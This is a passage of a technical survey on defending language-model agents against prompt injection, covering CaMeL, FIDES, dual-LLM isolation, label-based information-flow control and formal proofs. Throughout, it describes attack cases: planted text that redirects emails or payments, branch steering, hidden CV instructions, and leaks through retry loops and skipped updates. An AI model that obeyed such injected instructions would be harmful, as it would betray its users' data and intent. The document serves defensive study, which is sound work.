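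Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner makes a sensible plan: find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. The quarantined model does the extracting, and text that an attacker has planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The document then goes to the attacker, as the payment did in Girrens and Wang's invoice example. Willison had not noticed this flaw until researchers at Google DeepMind described it in 2025.

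An agent can also leak private data when it sends a message to the correct recipient. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a plan that reads a user's private notes and an outsider's email, asks the quarantined model for a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the outsider. A computer-checked proof confirms that this agent can leak the notes, because an injection in the email can cause the quarantined model to quote them. An honest reply would have depended only on the email, so the planner could have avoided the leak by not giving the quarantined model the notes, but the dual-LLM pattern does not require this.

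### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

Google DeepMind's response was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The planner sees only this request, and from it writes a complete program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

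```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we are meeting tomorrow")
```

CaMeL's *interpreter*, the ordinary software that runs the program, records which values came from which others. An outsider may have written `message`, so the interpreter treats `address`, which came from it, as untrusted too. The program can also require the quarantined model to return output formatted as an email address. This stops the model from returning a paragraph of instructions, but it doesn't stop it from returning the attacker's address.

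CaMeL's labels, called *capabilities*, record each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The policy receives the tool's name, its arguments and their capabilities, then either permits the call or refuses it with a reason. In Willison's example, the policies always allow fetching the last email but allow sending only to a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the message is sent; otherwise, the assistant can ask the user. An attacker who planted an address in Bob's meeting notes would now have to get it past this check.

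Label creep affects this design too. When Dongol added CaMeL-style labels to the agent that replies to an outsider, the monitor stopped the leak by blocking every reply, even one that contained nothing from the private notes.

Policies also matter for control flow, because a planner can write a program that lets an attacker choose which tools to call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests in which CaMeL received a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool, so the file's author could select the tools. Attacks succeeded this way with policy checks off, and turning the checks on blocked every attack. But CaMeL's tracking has gaps, which the section on machine-checked proofs covers.

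A similar problem explains the attack on Peters-Gill and colleagues' system of several cooperating CaMeL agents. One agent's program inserted an untrusted value into a message to a second agent. The second agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request, so it followed the injection and added an extra email to its plan. To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner sees only the names of the data values. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against this version.

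CaMeL has an incidental benefit for privacy. The planner must be a capable model, which may have to run on a company's servers, but it never receives the contents of the user's files. Extracting an address from those files is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

### Policies somebody has to maintain

The CaMeL paper states that it does not fully solve prompt injection. Users have to specify and maintain security policies, and frequent approval requests can tire them into approving everything. Willison shared both concerns and said he struggled with access policies even after two decades of involvement in application security. In 2023 he had predicted that approval requests would fail as a general defence because people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

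*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes sorting actions by risk, so that moving a file to a shared folder needs at most a quick confirmation, while sending money always needs stronger approval. This would reduce interruptions, but somebody would still have to classify the actions.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that critics compare systems like CaMeL with the wrong alternative. Many agents already ask for approval before most consequential actions, whereas an agent that tracks its data needs to ask only when an action fails a policy. On AgentDojo, basic tracking of this kind cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. They counted an approval wherever an action failed a policy during a successful task and assumed that the user would say yes, so they measured how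 often people would have to decide but not how well they would do it.

They also suggest asking the user to approve data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs and each needs a consequential tool call, the user could declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten calls. This is much less tiring, but a mistake does more harm because the email can then influence all the later calls.

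CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they cannot naturally express some sensible rules, such as one that a security team must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before the agent finishes. They also detect a forbidden call only when the program reaches it, possibly after a long and expensive analysis. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore add a check of the whole program before it runs. If the program could break a rule, their system sends the planner a description of the failing sequence of steps, and the planner can try to write a better program.

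### Plans made before seeing the data

CaMeL's planner commits to a program before any part of the system has read the relevant files. This causes little difficulty for Willison's original request, because a program can go through the action items in an email and add each one to a list. Carrying out the action items is much harder, because they determine which tools the assistant needs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on legitimate tasks came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as if the dates were correct. The planner also needed the format of every tool's output in advance, so the researchers added it to the tool descriptions. Even so, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered the success rate by an average of 13.4 percentage points for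 the two strongest models on one benchmark. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) point out in *Twin Agent* that plans fixed in advance suit software engineering especially badly, because a programmer repeatedly runs code, looks at what failed and revises the explanation.

A planner can compensate for not reading untrusted text by preparing for more possibilities. Foerster and colleagues applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen, so its program has to allow for cookie notices, failed clicks and browsers that are already open. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that did not run. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without this isolation.

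Extra branches also give an attacker more paths to choose from. Foerster and colleagues showed that misleading content on a web page could make the quarantined model report something false, so that the program took a permitted branch that served the attacker. They call this *branch steering*. Policies do little to prevent it, because the same click can log a user in or delete a file depending on what is on the screen.

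### Six ways to trade usefulness for isolation

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described six designs, including the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubted that general-purpose agents built on current language models could give reliable guarantees, so every design gives up some generality.

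| Pattern | How it isolates | What an attacker may still influence | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action runs, if the attacker can write the request | Any request the developers did not foresee, and any use of the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | The contents of those calls | Steps whose need appears only later |
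| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | The answer about the attacker's own document | Tasks that don't divide by document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only through variables | The text in the variables | Planning based on what the text says |
| Code then execute (CaMeL's pattern) | The planner writes a program before anything reads the data | Values, and choices between existing branches | Steps the program does not anticipate |
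| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Whatever the software derived from the prompt and kept | Replies that respond to details of the prompt |

Unlike the others, context minimisation protects a business from its own users. For example, a customer might try to manipulate a car dealer's chatbot into offering a large discount. The system can turn the customer's message into a database query, then delete the message before the model writes up the results.

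Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several of the patterns on an assistant that organises files. A model with full use of the command line can attempt any request, but an injection in any file it reads can also make it attempt anything. A fixed menu of commands removes that danger, but it also removes most of the benefit of a language model, which can recognise a tax document without exact search terms. If the model commits in advance to using only "search" and "move", an injection can still use those two commands to put a sensitive file in a public folder. The best design they consider uses one isolated model call per file, which may answer only whether the file is about tax. A malicious file can then cause itself to be moved to the wrong place, but it cannot affect the other files.

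In one proposed design for screening job applications, the planner writes a summary with blanks, such as "The best candidate has [number] more years of experience than the others." Isolated models extract the years from each résumé, and a program does the subtraction. This protects the comparison from hidden instructions, but an applicant could still plant text that inflates their own total, and nothing checks whether the résumés are true. The employer also gets only the kind of summary that the planner prepared in advance.

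Coding assistants are harder to protect because they need to learn from outside documentation. In the safest option that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model converts the documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The coding model loses all the explanations and examples. Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubted that even this was safe, since a short function name can suggest a harmful command.

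Hu and colleagues deliberately accept a risk of that kind. In their design, a model that reads untrusted text sends hints to one that can act. They keep the hints short because, in their experience, successful attacks on the strongest models need long injections. The hints let the acting model adapt as it works, which CaMeL's planner cannot do. But the protection depends on how current models respond to short attacks, and a cleverer attacker could weaken it without any change to the software.

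Google's Chrome browser isolates the model that checks actions instead of the planner. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planner that reads web pages and can therefore react to them. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, sees only metadata about each action the planner proposes and can veto it. Parker says that the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design. Web text cannot reach the critic directly, but the planner proposing the action has read the page, and approval still depends on a model's judgement. Chrome therefore adds other safeguards, including limiting which sites the agent may use and asking the user to confirm purchases.

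## FIDES: labels on data and answers limited to a few options

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, keeps the ordinary agent loop. The planner requests one tool call, receives as much of the result as is safe, and then chooses the next step. CaMeL's planner, by contrast, has to write its whole program before any part of the system reads the data. To protect the planner, FIDES borrows variables and a quarantined model from the dual-LLM pattern, and it uses labels to decide when they are needed.

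### Labels, joins and the check before each tool call

Every message in the conversation carries an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. Tools label their results either as a whole or field by field, so an email can have a trusted timestamp and an untrusted body.

FIDES also labels the context as a whole with the *join*, or least upper bound, of the labels of all the messages in it. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a context window a model used, so everything the model writes inherits the context's label. A tool's result takes the join of the labels on the request, its arguments and any stored data the tool reads. If a trusted, public context receives an untrusted email that only Ana and Ben may see, the context and every later request become untrusted and readable only by Ana and Ben.

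Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares these labels with the tool's policy. One basic policy permits a consequential call only if its label is trusted. Another lets a call send data only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. The second policy does not stop an injection from choosing the action, but it limits the damage because the data can go only to people already allowed to see it.

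Developers can require both policies or accept either one. If either is enough, a user can deliberately share a private file with somebody new, because the request comes from a trusted context. An injected email still cannot cause the same disclosure. Security researchers call this property *robust declassification*.

### Hiding only what would raise the label

With only these checks, an agent loses access to most of its tools as soon as it reads one outside email. Hiding every tool result from the planner would avoid this, but then the planner couldn't respond to any of the results.

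FIDES compares the label of each piece of a tool result with the context's current label. If showing the piece would raise the context's label, FIDES stores the piece in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees the rest of the result as usual. For a list of emails, it might see the timestamps, with variable names in place of the subjects and bodies. If the context is already untrusted, hiding another untrusted email would protect nothing, so FIDES shows it.

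When the planner uses a variable as an argument, FIDES substitutes the stored content just before the policy check. The content keeps its own label and the request keeps the context's label, so a policy can treat them differently. A policy for sending messages might require a trusted request and a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text. The assistant could then send a manager the email summary that a plain label check blocks. A stricter policy could also require trusted text, which would guard against a manipulated summary but prevent the assistant from sending any summary at all.

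The planner can also call a tool named `inspect`, which copies a variable's content into the context and raises the context's label to match. The planner can then use the text of the email, but it can no longer take actions that require a trusted context.

### Learning one bit from a mailbox

For some tasks the planner has to learn something about the hidden data before it can choose the next step. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. Suppose one email proposes a meeting on Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie.

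1. The planner calls the tool that reads emails, and FIDES stores their text in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and specifies that the answer must be a Boolean, meaning true or false. FIDES stores the answer in another variable.
3. The planner inspects the answer and sees "true".
4. The planner asks the quarantined model to extract the event details in the format the calendar tool expects. FIDES stores these too.
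5. The planner requests the calendar event and gives the name of the variable that holds the details.

If the answer is false, the planner stops after step 3. Either way, it never reads who wants to meet or when.

Step 2 depends on *constrained decoding*, in which the software running a model lets it output only tokens that fit a specified format. FIDES adds each answer's type to the answer's label and ranks the types by how much information they can carry, from a Boolean (the least) to a choice from a fixed list to free text (the most).

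The context becomes untrusted at step 3, so the usual policy would block the creation of the event. The developer has to permit an exception for untrusted data whose type has few enough possible values. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard names for such exceptions. *Endorsement* lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and *declassification* releases restricted data when a policy authorises it.

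The argument for the exception is that whoever wrote the email controls at most 1 bit of the plan. They control much more of the event, because the date and the guest list reach the calendar through the variable from step 4. The 1-bit limit also applies to each answer separately, so every answer the planner reads can give them another bit of influence. The label does not record how many answers the planner has read, because the join of two Booleans is another Boolean.

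The content of the options matters as well as their number. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a list such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. If an attacker can control that choice, selecting "forward" may be enough for the attack to succeed.

### Explicit secrecy and the flows it leaves open

FIDES enforces *explicit secrecy*, a confidentiality property weaker than noninterference. It requires that if the sequence of tool calls an agent actually made were applied to stored data that differed only in its secrets, all the public data would end up the same. Formally, let g be the combined effect of the calls on the stored data. If two sets of data, d₁ and d₂, agree on everything public, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also agree on everything public.

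This definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it does not cover implicit flows. In the calendar example, the new event reveals that there was a meeting request. An agent that had read more of the mailbox could reveal more through which tools it called and in what order. Answer types with only a few options also reduce these flows, since they limit how much hidden data can affect the planner's choices.

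The definition leaves out timing too. Costa and colleagues point out that TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on smartphones, was limited to the same property. The section on machine-checked proofs covers formal criticism of FIDES.

### Attacks on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. It contains 97 user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and 36 injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals. Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment and planted the attacker's instructions in data that the tools return. They chose an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the planner and the quarantined model.

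| Agent | Successful injections without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 0 |
| Agent that hides all untrusted results | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Without the policy checks, FIDES's planner could inspect untrusted text and then follow instructions in it. This version failed 21 times, about as often as Tool Filter, a defence that asks a model at the start to discard any tools the task doesn't need, which failed 20 times. Hiding data in variables therefore stopped most of the attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest.

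These are the counts after manual correction. AgentDojo's automatic scoring gave 160 for the basic agent, 23 for FIDES without checks and 3 for FIDES with checks. Some of the discarded cases were clear scoring errors, in which the agent requested a tool call but the policy blocked it. Others were actions that the policy allowed, such as adding a calendar event with no participants. A third group changed only the assistant's words, for example by making it recommend a place the attacker wanted to promote. A user who followed that recommendation might well consider the attack successful. FIDES does not try to prevent this, although the text keeps its untrusted label and an interface could show the label to the user.

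The zeros also depend on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task targeted it. Every field where the benchmark could place an attack was therefore untrusted. This fairly tests the checks when the labels are right, but a developer labelling a real mailbox doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will target.

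The policies were also fairly permissive. For many actions, including sending money, they required a trusted decision to call the tool but did not check the labels on its arguments. They would not have stopped the invoice attack that Girrens and Wang describe, in which the agent follows the correct steps but sends the payment to the wrong account.

### How many tasks still succeed

The table gives the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The last column is the unweighted average across the four environments.

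| Agent and model | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks (GPT-4o) | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks (GPT-4o) | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| All untrusted results hidden, with checks (GPT-4o) | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 | 45.9 |
| FIDES, no checks (GPT-4o) | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks (GPT-4o) | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
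| Basic, no checks (o1) | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| Basic, with checks (o1) | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, no checks (o1) | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| FIDES, with checks (o1) | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It completed fewer tasks than an agent with no protection, by 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. Much of the improvement from o1 came from handling variables properly, whereas GPT-4o mixed up their names and often failed to consult the quarantined model when it needed to.

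Travel was the exception. Many of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks, so the checks rarely hindered the basic agent, while FIDES still had to handle the variables.

Costa and colleagues also sorted the tasks by what information the planner needs. In 26 of the 97, it only needs to pass variables from one tool to another. In 51, the quarantined model has to read or summarise something, but the sequence of tool calls stays the same whatever the data contains. In the remaining 20 or so, the right sequence depends on the hidden data. Tasks of this last kind make up 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but 43.8% in banking and 42.9% in Slack.

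Limited answer types exist for tasks of this last kind, but the planner in the evaluation did not use constrained decoding, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most of AgentDojo. In one example run, a user wanted a Paris hotel booked only if its rating was above 4. The planner revealed one answer, "true", from the quarantined model and made the booking, but the software did not force the answer to be a Boolean. The experiments therefore did not test the argument that one untrusted bit is safe to act on.

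Some of the failures were intentional, because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES cannot distinguish from obeying an injection. In a stranger case, the task was to change the user's password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates of transactions but not their descriptions. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without inspecting anything else. This broke no policy, and the task succeeded. The attacker did not influence the decision, but the planner ignored evidence that a careful person would have checked.

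*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people must assign FIDES's policies by hand and that it is unclear how often the system would halt. Tests on AgentDojo only partly resolve this, because a different set of tools would need different policies and would trigger them at a different rate.

### The experimental release

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an assistant that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the example, an outsider submits a report containing instructions for the assistant to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment.

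Suppose the planner reads the report and follows its instructions. The framework lets it open the file, but the file is labeled private, so the context becomes private too. The tool for posting comments accepts only public contexts, so the framework blocks the comment or sends it to a person for approval. By default, the framework would also have hidden the outsider's report from the planner, which requires extra calls to a quarantined model.

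The most worrying limit that Microsoft acknowledges is that a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. Developers label each data source themselves. If they forget to label a tool that fetches web pages, the system gives strangers' text the same standing as the developer's own instructions, with no visible failure. Treating unlabelled tools as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work, and Microsoft asked developers whether they would accept that.

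The other limits mostly make the system less convenient to use. Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the text. Each approval request covers one tool call and does not show the user the full reasoning behind the labels. The quarantined model can answer one question but cannot hold a longer exchange.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant, but only for selected tools. The labels on GitHub data are coarse. Material from public repositories is labelled public and untrusted, and material from private ones is labelled private and trusted, so the system in effect trusts everyone who can write to a private repository.

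Labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, is curious about them. After the assistant has read both emails, Alex is the only permitted reader of anything it writes, so it cannot reply to Marco without asking. This restriction would stop the model from leaking the figures by mistake, but it would also delay a harmless reply about something else. Microsoft lists constrained answers among its future directions.

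### Planners that know the policies

FIDES does not show its planner which policies apply to its tools. The planner may therefore inspect a variable unnecessarily, with no warning that doing so will block a tool it needs later. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES in 2026, addresses this by showing the planner the policy for each tool and the current label of its own context. Before inspecting a variable, the planner must write down why it needs the content and which tool calls it will make afterwards. It may also ask the user to endorse the data, as the previous section described.

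Kolluri and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking a person for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the share was 24.3% for an agent that asks before every consequential action, 35.5% for one with basic label checks, 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals over its completed tasks and FIDES needed 36.8, although PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

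They also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. None diverted PRUDENTIA, and it never needed an approval. But WASP is an easy case for this kind of defence, because the users only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, and an agent can do both without reading untrusted text.

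### Labels that outlast a conversation

An assistant that saves results for later tasks has to save their labels too. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who has an assistant save an invoice's details on Monday and says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday" on Tuesday. If the planner reads the saved text on Tuesday, an injection saved on Monday can take effect. Their system, SPA, stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of the result's contents.

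Unlike FIDES, SPA tracks implicit flows. Any step inside an "if" inherits the label of the data its condition tests. If the calendar tool required trusted input, SPA would reject the plan in the meeting example, because an untrusted answer determines whether the event is created.

Girrens and Wang rewrote AgentDojo's tasks as conversations in which later requests depend on earlier results. Label checks lowered the completion rate from 62.5% to 35.3%. With the checks on, later plans retrieved the stored result they needed in 89.9% of cases where one existed. The rate falls to 73.4% if cases where the earlier step stored nothing count as failures.

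Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of these tests, but this is weak evidence about the labels' effect, because the rate was only 0.3% without them and 0.6% even when later planners could read the stored text directly. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks hardly test delayed injection. The reason to expect protection against it is that the planner never receives the stored text.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to the command line, where it is hard to know in advance what a command will do because even a short one can start a program that opens dozens of files. The system watches which files and network addresses the command uses, and joins their labels as it runs. It holds back changes to files until a policy check has passed. It checks network requests before sending them, since nobody can recall data that a server has already received. Labels stay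 attached to the saved files, so a new conversation that opens one inherits its restrictions.

FLOWSH needed fewer approvals than a permissive sandbox that requested approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. FLOWSH cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on office-style work and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. However, the task completion rate fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively. Users may also make better decisions when they get fewer requests. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding assistant and pay less attention as requests accumulate.

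FLOWSH still tracks influence conservatively. It gives one label to everything a command produces, and counts a file as an input even if the command opened it without reading anything. It also gives everything from one web address the same label, which works poorly for a site like GitHub that hosts the work of millions of people.

### Measuring how much gets through

Shim and colleagues tried to replace this worst-case assumption with a model's estimate of whether an outgoing message reveals anything private. In their system, FLOWSEAL, ordinary code intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the content might derive from protected records, a separate model compares it with those records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model has no access to the conversation, in which somebody may be manipulating the agent. Across their tests, between 0 and 3.3% of protected items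 leaked, and FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best competing defence.

The code guarantees that the check runs, but the check can be wrong, so the leak rate has to be measured. Ordinary code enforces FIDES's policies too, and the language model decides only what to request and what to inspect. Shim and colleagues therefore misread FIDES when they criticise it for leaving enforcement to the model.

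*GIF* measures influence inside the model. It takes a passage of the input, slightly changes the numbers that represent it, and calculates how far the model's probabilities for the next token move. If they hardly move, the passage has little influence on that token. The score for a passage is

½ Σᵢ log(1 + τλᵢ),

where each λᵢ is the strength of the model's response to changes in one independent direction and τ sets the size of the changes.

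In the main example, an assistant screens job applicants, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, which the assistant follows. *GIF* attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. A policy could flag this recommendation because the untrusted instruction influenced it more than the trusted criteria did, whereas ordinary labels would mark any recommendation based on a CV as untrusted.

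A proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, shows that the score does not understate the true flow of information for very small changes to a given prompt. The proof does not cover large changes, which attackers can make. FIDES's limit of 1 bit for a Boolean answer is cruder, but it holds whatever the email contains.

As a detector, the method caught nearly all the violations in three benchmarks, though with false alarms. When it picked out suspicious passages for a small model to judge, the two together matched or beat GPT-5.5 on a score that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, at less than an eightieth of the cost. Estimates from small models also held for models up to 200 times larger, so the method could be usable when a company does not give outsiders access to its model's internals.

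## Machine-checked proofs about isolated agents

FIDES stopped every attack in its tests when its policy checks were on, but no test suite can include every email an attacker might write. A proof can cover all of them if it describes the system correctly. Long proofs about software are easy to get wrong, so two research projects in 2026 had a computer check every step. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) used the proof checker Lean in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, and Dongol used a similar one, Isabelle/HOL. The computer confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people still have to judge whether those definitions fit a real agent.

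### Two leaks in CaMeL and a complaint about FIDES

CaMeL records where each value came from, and it can also track when a secret determines which part of a program runs. If a program would email an outsider only when the user's bank balance is above some threshold, CaMeL blocks the email. But its interpreter raises the label on a variable only when the program changes that variable. Garby and colleagues point out that a skipped change can reveal just as much. If a secret condition determines whether the program updates a variable, the old value shows that the update did not happen, yet the variable keeps its public label. This is the problem with Denning's `if a = 0 then b := 0`, and computer scientists have known about it since the 1970s.

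CaMeL's other leak is in its retry loop, which is ordinary Python code outside the interpreter. When a program fails, the loop requests another from the planner and runs it. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal 1 bit. Most systems of this kind allow one such bit per run, but CaMeL's labels don't cover the retry loop, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors the error messages that carry over between attempts, but without a formal guarantee.

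Testing would probably not have found either leak. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished. They found the leaks by studying how CaMeL's interpreter passes labels along.

Garby and colleagues object to FIDES for a different reason, because its gaps are deliberate. FIDES does not track secrets through the choice of action, and its design allows an exception for answers with only a few possible values. They call each choice defensible, but object that a reviewer looking at a particular run cannot tell whether a value that passed was a harmless exception or a real leak. They add that explicit secrecy is weakest in systems where data can easily become instructions, as when a model writes code. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the limit, describing explicit secrecy, together with rules about which actions may happen, as the most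 that this kind of tracking can enforce. They consider it enough to stop most practical prompt injections.

### A small language for agents

The LLMbda calculus is a tiny programming language with exact rules for what every program does. It extends the lambda calculus, a standard mathematical model in which programs consist of functions. It adds what an agent needs: a conversation with a language model, a way to run code the model writes, and labels on every value. In the simplest version, the labels mark a value as untrusted, secret, both or neither.

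As in FIDES, the conversation has a label too, and everything the model writes inherits it. If the model writes code, the code runs with that label, and its results carry it.

Two operations let a program avoid contaminating its main conversation. *Forking* makes a temporary copy of the conversation and discards it once the program has an answer. *Clearing* empties the current conversation. A program that forks, clears the copy and then asks a question has created a quarantined model, so a programmer can write the dual-LLM pattern in a few lines of code and use it where it helps. CaMeL and FIDES instead build the pattern into their architecture.

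Garby and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that has to remind Bob about a meeting. Bob's last email contains a planted postscript asking for a cancellation. An ordinary tool-calling agent, which reads the email in the same conversation where it chooses its actions, sent the cancellation. In the protected version, the planner wrote a program before anything read the email. The program fixed the subject and body of the reminder, and used a forked and cleared conversation only to extract the sender's address. The email tool rejected any message with an untrusted subject or body. The protected agent sent the reminder, and injected text could not have changed its subject or body. The address was still untrusted, and the tool's policy in this example did not check the recipient, so an attacker could have redirected the message.

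To prevent CaMeL's skipped-change leak, the language forbids a program from adding to a public conversation while a secret condition controls which steps it runs. Suppose a program tells the model that x is false, then, if a secret is true, tells it that x is true, and finally asks for x. When the secret is true, the interpreter stops the program at the second message. Marking the conversation as secret at that point instead would not prevent the leak, because when the secret is false, the program would skip the message, the conversation would stay public, and the model's answer would reveal the secret.

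### Why the theorem is about probabilities

The main theorem is a form of noninterference. If a program is run from two starting points that differ only in data hidden from an observer, the results must look the same to that observer. For confidentiality, this means secrets do not affect public results. For integrity, it means an attacker who rewrites untrusted data cannot change anything that still has a trusted label.

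This is harder to state for language models because their output is partly random. Two runs that start identically can end differently, so the theorem compares the probability of each visible result rather than the results themselves.

Programs can also fail to finish, because they loop forever or because a label check stops them. Whether this happens may depend on a secret, and no general method can predict whether a program will finish. Garby and colleagues therefore follow the usual practice of letting secrets influence whether a program finishes, but nothing else. Theorists call a guarantee with this exception *termination-insensitive*.

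Randomness and unfinished runs are hard to handle together. A program might toss a fair coin and report the result, but get stuck after heads if the secret is A and after tails if the secret is B. The secret affects only whether the program finishes, yet anyone who sees "tails" knows that the secret is A. Garby and colleagues tried an obvious definition, which compares only the results of finished runs, and found it was wrong. It would reject this program, because those results are always tails for A and always heads for B.

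Under their definition, a program passes if some list of probabilities, adding up to at most 1, is at least as high as both lists for every result. In the coin example, secret A gives tails with probability ½ and secret B gives heads with probability ½. A list with ½ for heads and ½ for tails covers both, so the program passes.

The definition also limits how much can leak. If d₁ and d₂ are the chances that the program fails to finish with each secret, then

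Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2,

where Δ measures how far apart the two sets of visible results are, from 0 (identical) to 1. The coin program reaches this limit, with all three quantities equal to ½. A program that fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with another can have a Δ of at most 0.03. If it always finishes, the visible results must have exactly the same probabilities. This limit applies to one run, and the leaks can add up if something outside the language keeps restarting the program.

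The proof uses a hypothetical second interpreter that skips any step that hidden data would affect and uses an empty value instead. This interpreter never reads hidden data, so it behaves identically from both starting points. Skipping steps can only make a program more likely to finish, so the second interpreter's probabilities are at least as high as those of both real runs, which is what the definition requires.

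The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a compromised model writes during a run. It describes the same Lean program that calls the model, so nobody has to write a second version that might behave differently. The proof does not cover the code that contacts the model over the network, and the tools' developer still has to label data sources correctly and put checks where they are needed.

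### Endorsing untrusted data

Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted data, such as paying a bill described in a file. The language has an operation for this, `endorse`, which relabels a value as trusted. It has no effect in code that runs with an untrusted label, so attackers who get the agent to run injected code cannot use that code to endorse their own data. This protection fails if an earlier endorsement has marked the attacker's text as trusted. Garby and colleagues describe a stricter version that cannot endorse the same data twice.

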